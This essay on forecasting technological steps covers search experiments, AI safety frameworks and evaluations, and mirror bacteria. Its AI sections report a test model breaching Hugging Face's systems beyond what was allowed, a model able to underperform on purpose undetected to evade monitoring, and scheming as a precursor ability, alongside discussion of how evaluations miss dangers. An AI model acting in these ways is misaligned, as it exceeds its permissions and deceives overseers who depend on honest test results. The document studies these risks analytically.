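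In the harder maze, the corridors that led towards the goal were dead ends, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, goal-directed search in 3, and choosing networks at random in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports results from an even harder maze, where novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in none.

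The researchers designed these mazes so that closeness to the goal would mislead the search, so the results don't show how often closeness misleads elsewhere. Novelty search also depended on a confined space. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could score well for novelty by wandering off in new directions outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. Technology has far more room for pointless novelty than a maze does, so ignoring the goal is not a general method for finding the missing steps.

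### Pictures that nobody was aiming for

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. It was not designed to mislead search programs. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked the most appealing ones, and the software made 15 variations on them. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and a car.

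Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set six of these pictures as targets. They used the same software but replaced the visitor with a score for how closely a picture matched the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations visitors needed | Successful runs out of 20 |
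|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The visitors who bred the skull looked at about 1,100 pictures (74 × 15), while the program scored 4.5 million in each run and never produced it. The skull's ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which a program selecting for resemblance to a skull would discard. Woolley and Stanley point out that a better measure of resemblance would have hindered the search further, because it would have penalised those ancestors more heavily.

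The comparison is partly unfair to the program, because it had to find that particular skull, while the visitors could stop at any picture they liked and one happened to be a skull. Woolley and Stanley accept that a person who tried to breed the same skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail too.

The failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues trained networks to draw the skull by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's connections together to reduce the error. This failed with the evolved network's original layout but worked once they rearranged it into regular layers. The trained network drew a perfect skull but had not captured the skull's symmetry, so small changes to its connections distorted the picture instead of producing a new face. Aiming directly at a goal can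 therefore achieve it but leave a poor starting point for the next step.

Removing the target isn't enough either. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues gave Picbreeder to AI models and let them choose whatever they liked (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The models' pictures were less varied than the human visitors' and changed less from one published picture to the next. The original discoveries seem to have depended partly on people's sense of what was worth keeping.

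### Can engineers do better than a search program?

The programs in these experiments were guided only by a score. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the maze is meant to represent problems whose steps nobody knows in advance. Engineers often know some of the steps because they can work out what a machine's parts must do. Frisch and Peierls included a uranium separation plant in their plan, though it looks nothing like an explosion, because they had calculated what a bomb required. Pursuing the Moon landing directly, as a fixed goal, succeeded because most of the steps were already clear.

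The vacuum tube is also a weaker example than it appears. Someone who wanted a computer in 1900 could have reasoned that it needed switches, and telephone engineers already had these in the form of electrical relays. Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer from relays in 1941. Someone reasoning from the goal could therefore have arrived at a slow computer without foreseeing that vacuum tubes would make computers faster.

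The experiments are therefore strongest as evidence against judging steps by their resemblance to the goal, a mistake people made when they listed humanlike faculties as the milestones for AI. They are much weaker evidence against deriving each requirement from the one after it, as exploratory engineering tries to do.

Forecasters can miss a step by looking in the wrong place. Companies developed powerful graphics chips mainly for video games, and researchers later found that the chips were also very good at training neural networks. A forecaster in 2005 who followed only AI laboratories would have missed one of the most important steps towards today's AI systems. The forecaster would have done better to write down the requirement, cheap arithmetic on a huge scale, and ask who else was willing to pay for it.

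### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought some steps are impossible to foresee, even in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for the second claim: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could fully describe a future discovery and show that it was correct would already have made it.

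The philosopher Nicholas Rescher quotes a 1920 comment that compares the scientist to a sailor and the forecaster to a scribe left on the dock: "If the scribe knew, the scientist would not have to make his voyage."

Nobody can prove a discovery in advance, because proving it would mean making it. In 1934, for example, nobody could have shown that neutrons split uranium and release more neutrons without discovering fission. Ida Noddack suggested that year that uranium nuclei might split, but she had no proof, so other people had little reason to plan around her guess.

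*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, from the University of Turku, sets out a related argument that even a forecaster who could describe a discovery would have no good reason to expect it, because the theory that implies it would lack support until somebody made the discovery. This is true of some discoveries but not all. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern of the known elements to predict an unknown one with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later chemists found that element, gallium, which has an atomic weight of just under 70.

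Popper's argument also doesn't rule out predicting that people will learn something. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to have the sequence of human DNA by 2005, though they could not have written it down at the time. The project announced in 2003 that it was finished.

A forecaster can also name the function a discovery must serve, as Szilard did when he described a reaction that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. But he did not know whether any element would react this way. The genome planners, by contrast, could reasonably set a date because they knew the sequence existed and had a method for reading it.

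Popper himself allowed for "technological prediction", which concerns what people would have to do to get a certain result, as opposed to "prophecy", which concerns what will happen. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about runaway machine intelligence somewhere between the two. "A bomb needs a chain reaction" was a technological prediction. "There will be a bomb by 1945" would have been a prophecy in 1934, but by 1943 it was a fairly ordinary engineering estimate.

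Demand makes discovery a little more predictable. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* observes that people try to achieve the things they want, and that this influences what they learn. A forecaster who can identify something people badly want to do can expect them to search for a way to do it, but can't count on them finding one.

Stepping-stone reasoning is weakest when nobody has imagined the endpoint, because people can't list the missing functions of a technology they haven't thought of. Before the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, for example, physicists had no reason to ask what a bomb powered by atomic nuclei would require.

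### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the habit of treating early success as evidence that the remaining steps will be similar. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that this thinking already includes the assumption that the last step will succeed. The best-known illustration comes from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

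Height is a bad measure of progress towards the moon, because a monkey climbing a tree does get closer to it. A rocket has to reach about 11 kilometres a second to get there, and climbing trees does nothing to achieve that speed. In 1944, Germany's V-2 rocket covered less than a thousandth of the distance, but it reached about 1.6 kilometres a second, roughly a seventh of the speed needed. Its successors needed more thrust, several stages and better guidance. The V-2 was a real step because these problems, though hard, were recognisably problems of rocketry.

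In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), Bar-Hillel imagined a Russian sentence of 20 words, each with two possible English meanings. That allows about a million translations (2^20). If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 translations remain (3^4). Bar-Hillel expected the remaining ambiguities to take many times more effort than those already resolved, and a few to defeat every program, even though the work looks almost finished at that stage.

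Self-driving cars show the same pattern. Mitchell recalls predictions that 10 million of them would be on the road by 2020. Early cars could already handle most ordinary driving, but forecasters underestimated the work left on rare situations, which took years longer. The early demonstrations were still a step toward the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several cities.

### When is an early success good evidence?

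An early success can be called a first step even if it doesn't lead to the next one. To judge whether it does, it helps to ask how likely the same success would have been if the route were a dead end.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a route leads to some endpoint. If it does, an early demonstration has a 90 percent chance of working. If the demonstration would also work 80 percent of the time on a dead-end route, its success raises the forecaster's estimate only to 53 percent. If it would work only 20 percent of the time on a dead-end route, success raises the estimate to 82 percent. If it is equally likely to work on either kind of route, success is no evidence and the estimate stays at 50 percent.

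Mitchell gives three examples of AI systems that people called steps towards something much bigger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and the language model GPT-3. The methods behind Deep Blue and Watson contributed little to today's general-purpose systems. But developers built GPT-3's successors partly by scaling up the same approach, and these successors can now prove famous conjectures. Someone who dismissed all three systems in 2021 would have been right about Deep Blue and Watson but badly wrong about GPT-3, the most important of the three.

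Observers at the time had some basis for telling them apart. A faster Deep Blue would have played better chess and done nothing else. Larger language models had already improved at many different tasks, including some they hadn't been specifically trained to do. This was evidence that more of the same input would overcome several of the remaining obstacles, though it didn't prove that the improvement would continue.

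### Walls that people got past

Critics of first-step thinking can make the opposite mistake and treat the next obstacle as permanent. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen", a sentence from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that it means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to work this out, and he thought that idea too absurd to discuss.

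For decades Bar-Hillel seemed to be right, and in 1996 Macklovitch titled a paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. *The Box is in the Pen* (He et al., 2020) tested translation systems on ambiguities that require common sense. Given a correct and an incorrect translation, the systems favoured the correct one at most 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

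Language models then overcame the obstacle. The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026) describes asking Claude about the sentence. Claude answered that the pen was probably a playpen or an animal pen, because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. Since Bar-Hillel's example was presumably in the training data, the blogger also tried a new one, "what suit was the king", which Claude took to be about playing cards. Two questions prove little, but Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, also conclude that language models' success at translation calls Dreyfus's criticisms into question, at least if we judge by behaviour.

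Bar-Hillel was right about the missing function, since good translation requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and he was right that researchers in 1959 had no way to supply it. But he wrongly concluded that no program could ever have it, because he imagined people entering the facts by hand. Models later absorbed much of that knowledge from ordinary text. Polhem had made the same mistake about flight.

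Other obstacles are less fundamental than they look. In 1968 the AI researcher Seymour Papert mocked Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, claiming that Dreyfus had argued a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert's summary is hostile, but if it is fair, Dreyfus had mistaken an engineering problem for a philosophical one. A robot at Bell Labs was playing ping-pong by the late 1980s.

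### What histories leave out

Hindsight makes both errors harder to notice. When the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended, they judged that outcome more likely than people who had not heard the result did. They were largely unaware that knowing the answer had influenced them. Someone who reads that fission led to the bomb can easily feel that physicists should have foreseen it, and become too confident of spotting the next step.

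Histories of technology also introduce selection bias, because they follow the path that succeeded. Woolley and Stanley remark that people can see only in retrospect why the early pictures in the eye's ancestry might lead to an eye. A diagram of the skull's ancestry shows a few pictures in a neat line and omits the hundreds that visitors rejected on the way.

Suppose 100 demonstrations each look like the first step to an important technology, and 10 of them lead to one. A historian who studies those 10 technologies will find a promising first step behind each, but a forecaster should still give a new demonstration only about a 10 percent chance of leading to one. Estimating that chance requires counting radium-powered cars and IBM's xenon atoms as well as the V-2, though books that cover the V-2 rarely mention them.

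Stanley and Lehman's historical examples have this weakness too. They chose the vacuum tube because it led to something great, and an example chosen that way can't show how often undirected work leads nowhere, or how often people succeed by aiming at a goal. Their experiments are better evidence because the results include the failures.

### Checking for each error

To avoid missing steps, a forecaster should describe each one by its function, such as "switch" instead of "vacuum tube". The forecaster can then ask people in unrelated fields whether they are working on that function for their own reasons. If several groups map the steps separately, as Cremer and Whittlestone recommend, a step that appears on only one map deserves a closer look. These methods can't find a phenomenon that nobody has discovered, so the forecast should still allow for unlisted routes.

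To avoid overrating a step, the forecaster should list the remaining obstacles and ask whether more of what produced the early success would reduce each one. The forecaster should also measure progress in something the endpoint requires, such as a rocket's speed. Failed projects that once had equally good demonstrations give a rough idea of how often such steps lead to the endpoint.

Anyone who claims that an obstacle is permanent should likewise say which function is missing and why every way of supplying it would fail. Asking them in advance what result would change their mind makes it harder for them to name a new obstacle each time one is overcome.

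### Misses and false alarms

A miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose a precaution does 1 unit of harm and would halve the damage if a dangerous technology arrived. If the damage would be 10 units, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of arrival is above 20 percent. If the damage would be 10,000 units, it is worth taking above 0.02 percent, even though that can mean nearly 5,000 false alarms for every real one. A miss is worse still when the technology could cause human extinction, because nobody could learn from the mistake.

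This arithmetic is a good reason to take weak evidence seriously, but it can justify almost anything if the imagined damage is large enough. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.02 percent chance from a 0.002 percent chance for a technology that doesn't exist.

False alarms also do harm that the sum leaves out. Mitchell describes how inflated hopes for AI led to "AI winters", in which governments and companies cut funding. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. People who repeatedly warn of disasters that don't come can expect to lose their audience in much the same way, although the AI winters followed failed promises rather than failed warnings.

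A false alarm about a rival's progress toward a weapon can even help create the danger if the response is to race to build it first, as happened when the Allies feared a German atomic bomb.

Weak evidence can justify measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to speed up the technology, such as monitoring a missing step or drafting rules in advance. Expensive or risky measures need stronger evidence, unless waiting for it would leave too little time to act. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and the first clear warning comes two years before the weapon, governments have to start negotiating at least three years before the warning.

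## Can early abilities in AI systems warn of dangerous ones?

AI companies try to get early warning of dangerous abilities by testing their own models. They name an ability that could do great harm, work out which smaller abilities, called precursor abilities, a model would need for it, and test new models for those. If a model lacks one, the company infers that it also lacks the dangerous ability, and that slightly stronger models probably will too. If a model has one, the company strengthens its safeguards before models gain the dangerous ability. Polhem drew the same kind of inference about flying machines, but from observations of birds instead of tests.

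### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that links test results to safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains the reasoning most fully. The company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model needs to follow such a path. It sets an alert threshold below that level, leaving a safety buffer between the two. The alert should trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold. In April 2026 it added lower levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, though not yet for cyberattacks.

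OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

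- without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and its framework called for a halt to further development until the company had done so.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed, apparently because of automation. The company treats this ability partly as a warning about others, because automated research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly.

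Thresholds based on the speed of progress give late warnings. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is that a model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, AI will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the company can be sure a model has passed the test. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a research agent better than any human scientist, which is harder to test for. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

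The companies have also changed what they promise to do about a warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but after the change, a bad test result no longer commits Anthropic to stop unilaterally.

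### From High to Critical in six months

OpenAI has already applied its cyber thresholds in practice. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into practice systems, and that a newer model scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

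In August 2026 OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra. After a few days, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with new safeguards and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

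The lower threshold therefore gave about six months' notice of the higher one, and OpenAI used the time to improve its protections against misuse with each new model. But it was not ready for a Critical model. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that it was still planning the revision on 18 August 2026. Much of the work on Astra was on hold because the company had not finished moving it to more secure computers. Some development continued under stricter controls, although the 2025 framework called for a complete halt.

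OpenAI had also learned that a model can cause harm before it reaches the top threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how another unreleased OpenAI model, while being tested for hacking ability, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not rated that model Critical, since Astra was the first to get that rating. The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks, and may have prepared the company for Astra as much as the thresholds did.

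### Ranking abilities by how close they are

High and Critical are levels of the same ability, so they don't show which smaller abilities a model still lacks. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose breaking each dangerous ability into the skills it requires. In their analogy, a thief robbing a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them. They would group such skills into zones by how close they are to the dangerous ability. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system can't reason about undermining other people's oversight unless it can reason about others' ability to affect it.

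Zones can also be outlined, in general terms, for an AI system that attacks a well-defended computer network by itself. The furthest zone would contain the ability to understand what a piece of code does. Closer zones would contain the abilities to recognise a flaw in the code, show that an attacker could use it, and combine several flaws into a working attack. The closest zone would contain the ability to do all this against a defended target without help.

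It is hard to be sure that each skill is necessary. A program can find some flaws without understanding the code, by feeding software random inputs until it crashes. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw. Whether understanding code is a prerequisite therefore depends on how evaluators describe the endpoint. It is nearly a prerequisite for writing attacks on newly discovered flaws, but not for breaking into networks in general. If evaluators assume that a skill required for one route is required for all of them, they may declare a model safe because it lacks a skill it doesn't need.

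Skills in the furthest zones also make poor warnings because models acquire them so early. Every recent model understands code, so testing for that doesn't help predict when a serious attack will become possible. And the zones show only the order in which models acquire skills, not the timing, so two neighbouring zones might be two weeks or two years apart.

Still, a shared list of precursor abilities would have advantages over each company's own thresholds. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, argues that standards bodies should agree on one and keep it up to date. Companies would then test for the same abilities, and outsiders could check more easily whether a model had them. Pistillo and Stix also want companies to report each precursor ability to a government AI safety institute as soon as they find it. When Pistillo and Stix wrote, companies usually disclosed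 abilities only when they released a model. OpenAI did better with Astra, making its announcement 27 days before release, but by then the model was at or near the most dangerous level.

### When the gap is too short

Even a correct list of precursors helps only if there is enough time between the warning and the danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes three cases. In the intended case, a test detects the precursor early enough for the company to build safeguards. In another, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests, so both may appear between one test and the next. In the worst case, the dangerous ability appears without any earlier sign. This could happen if a third factor, such as a better training method, produced the precursor and the dangerous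 ability at the same time.

Suppose a precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability, a company tests for it every six months, and new safeguards take two months to build. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, there is a 67 percent chance (4/6) that a test detects it before the dangerous ability arrives. There is a 33 percent chance (2/6) that a test detects it within two months of its appearance, which is early enough to build the safeguards.

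If the company tests every two months, it has enough time to build the safeguards, because at least two months always remain when it detects the precursor. But if progress doubles in speed, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability shrinks to two months. Tests still detect the precursor before the dangerous ability appears, but they leave only one month on average, which is not enough to build the safeguards. If the gap shrank to one month, even daily tests would leave too little time.

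To be sure of enough time, a company needs the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability to be at least as long as the interval between tests plus the time needed to build safeguards. If the gap is shorter, the company can choose an earlier precursor and accept more false alarms, or build the safeguards before any alarm. Building them early is safer when progress is fast, and OpenAI's framework partly called for it. The company planned to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

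This arithmetic assumes that a test detects the precursor whenever it is present. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of a common type in software. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A company that had set a warning threshold of 50 percent would have seen the model cross it without further training. OpenAI likewise treats each test result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

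Test results are even harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

How useful a late warning is depends on who would cause the harm. A company worried about criminals using a model can test it after training and decide not to release it, provided nobody steals it first. But if the danger is that the model itself will act against its developers' wishes, as in the Hugging Face breach, training and testing it may already be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that companies should not rely on evaluations as their main way of making AI safe. That is sound advice, but evaluations are still useful when a company can withhold a model after a late warning.

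### How long have the gaps been?

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly at all. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and that seemed to emerge abruptly in larger ones. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that scores that gave partial credit rose more smoothly. Evaluators can therefore get earlier warnings by giving partial credit. But one failed step can ruin a cyberattack, so the success rate of attacks may still jump.

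Recent scores have risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it launched in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The same model scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, another example of how much a result can depend on the tools around the model.

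ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, and most abilities may not improve this fast. But if a dangerous ability had improved as quickly, a company with a warning threshold of 10 percent would have had less than eight months before models reached 70 percent. A company that assessed its models twice a year might have tested them only once in that time.

Hacking ability has also jumped ahead of its trend. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

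A jump of seven months is longer than the time between OpenAI's first High model and its first suspicion that Astra was Critical. A company that based its buffer on the trend could have lost the whole buffer at once. The uneven progress is also a problem for a ranking by closeness. In the cyber example above, recognising a flaw comes before using one, so a company might watch for progress in finding flaws as a warning of better attacks. With Mythos, the ability to use flaws clearly improved, while the ability to find them may not have. This can happen because attackers can use flaws that others have already found and published, which many organisations are slow to fix.

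### Did mathematics give warning of the weaknesses in cryptography?

On 5 December 2026 the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

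Strong mathematical results had come first, at least in public. OpenAI had released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture 60 days earlier, and mathematicians had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Much of cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An AI system that finds new ideas about famous problems might also find a faster way to solve one of these, so anyone following the news had good reason to think such a discovery had become more likely.

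The warning was vague, though, because the proofs didn't indicate which algorithms were at risk, or whether any had a weakness to find. Software almost always contains flaws, but a cryptographic algorithm may be sound, and then no amount of mathematical ability will break it. Forecasters were in much the same position as Szilard in 1934, who knew what kind of reaction he needed but not whether any element would provide it.

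The warning was also short, and the companies themselves may have had none. They told the US government before the public, so they made the discoveries some time before 5 December, possibly before some of the proofs were published. Proving theorems and finding weaknesses in cryptography may also be two uses of the same ability. If so, this is an example of Barnett and Thiergart's worst case, in which the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together. The joint statement doesn't contain enough detail to settle this.

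Tests of hacking ability could easily have missed the problem too. Most measure whether a model can find or exploit flaws in software, and a model that does badly at this could still find a weakness in the mathematics of cryptography. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. People could have thought of attacks on cryptography, but a company still has to decide to look for them.

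The mathematical results were still enough to justify a precaution. Replacement standards already existed, and switching to them early costs money but does little harm if the alarm is false. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027, but they announced this together with the weaknesses, not when the Unique Games proof appeared in October.

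## What do the known steps say about mirror bacteria?

A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Nobody has made one yet. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had hoped to make one, argued against doing so. They based their argument on two unfinished lines of research and on what the finished organism would probably do. This is stepping-stone reasoning about a danger that most published estimates put at least a decade away.

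### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions that are mirror images of each other. The two versions have the same parts, but one may not fit where the other does, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-hand glove. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. On its own, it should work as well as its ordinary counterpart. Evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

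Immune systems detect microbes largely with molecules that fit other molecules, and a molecule that fits one version may not fit its mirror image. Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria that entered this way might multiply. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

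This conclusion depends on several inferences, some better supported than others. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins, a step it needs for some immune responses, and that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. James Smith, who co-wrote the article, points out that people born without a single important immune pathway often die young, and a mirror bacterium might evade several. But nobody has tested a whole mirror organism, and the mismatch could also hinder it. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert roundtable, reports that a mirror bacterium might be unable to do some of the things that make ordinary bacteria harmful, such as invading cells. The experts did not know how far this would offset its ability to evade the immune system.

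### From a letter in 1992 to a warning in 2024

In 1992 chemists reported making a mirror version of an enzyme from HIV. Two correspondents wrote to *Science* that people should think through the implications of mirror life before anyone created it, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of an American workshop. Scientists went on discussing the risk informally for decades. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that nobody assessed it thoroughly until mirror life began to look possible.

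In the meantime, biologists adopted mirror cells as a goal. Making them was one of the ideas at a US National Science Foundation workshop on new directions for synthetic biology in 2018 or 2019 (accounts differ). In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the biologist John Glass recalls that none of the 80 or 90 researchers in the room thought this was a bad idea. Several groups then received funding to start.

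Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who worked on mirror cells, has said that she missed the problem because she was working on one small part of it and was not trained to judge what the finished organism might do to ecosystems or human health. She writes in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that she changed her mind only when other people showed her the medical and environmental evidence. The main argument, that immune systems and predators depend on molecules that fit together, was probably available in 1992, but someone still had to ask immunologists and ecologists about an organism that only synthetic biologists were thinking about.

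The group that published the warning in December 2024 included all of these specialists. Most of them began as sceptics. Zimmer (2024) reports that they spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence against the danger. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," said the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper. "And we failed." Their search is reassuring, but people who still disagree may be best placed to find a refutation.

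### Two lines of research, one endpoint

The forecast combines two lines of research. The first makes mirror molecules. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long pieces of mirror DNA, and one laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build a mirror cell's proteins. The second aims to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, which nobody can do yet. If both succeed, someone could use the method for building an ordinary cell to build one from mirror parts.

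On this route, the slower line of work determines how soon a mirror bacterium could be built. Suppose an ordinary synthetic cell needs 15 more years of work, a full set of mirror parts needs 10, and combining the two takes another 5. The earliest date is then 20 years away, even if chemists finish the mirror parts in 5 years. As long as synthetic cells are further behind, news about mirror molecules is therefore of little use for predicting when a mirror bacterium could arrive.

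Agreeing to stop either before or after making the mirror parts would prevent a mirror bacterium if everyone complied, but the choice affects how long a violator would need to make one. Biologists have good reasons to build ordinary synthetic cells, and Adamala and colleagues want that work to continue. Suppose it does, and the synthetic cell exists after 15 years, using the same numbers as before. If everyone else had stopped working on mirror parts today, a violator would then need another 15 years to make the parts and combine them. If people had stopped only after finishing the mirror parts, a violator would need 5 years.

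### A decade or several decades?

Adamala and colleagues wrote that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away". A month later, the British roundtable reported some consensus that mirror organisms were "at least decades away". Both estimates are of the earliest date, and the second is at least ten years later. At least two scientists, Greg Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, belonged to both groups.

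The difference seems to come from assumptions about particular steps. The roundtable's notes treat an ordinary synthetic cell as a prerequisite for mirror life. They add that nobody understands how a collection of molecules becomes a living cell, and that there may be intermediate stages nobody can yet foresee. They do accept that a fundamental breakthrough could speed things up. In their *Science* article, Adamala and colleagues also describe the synthetic-cell route, but they consider others plausible, including one that would not begin with a synthetic cell. If they are right, slow progress on synthetic cells is less reassuring than it looks. A good forecast would allow for both unforeseen prerequisites and alternative routes.

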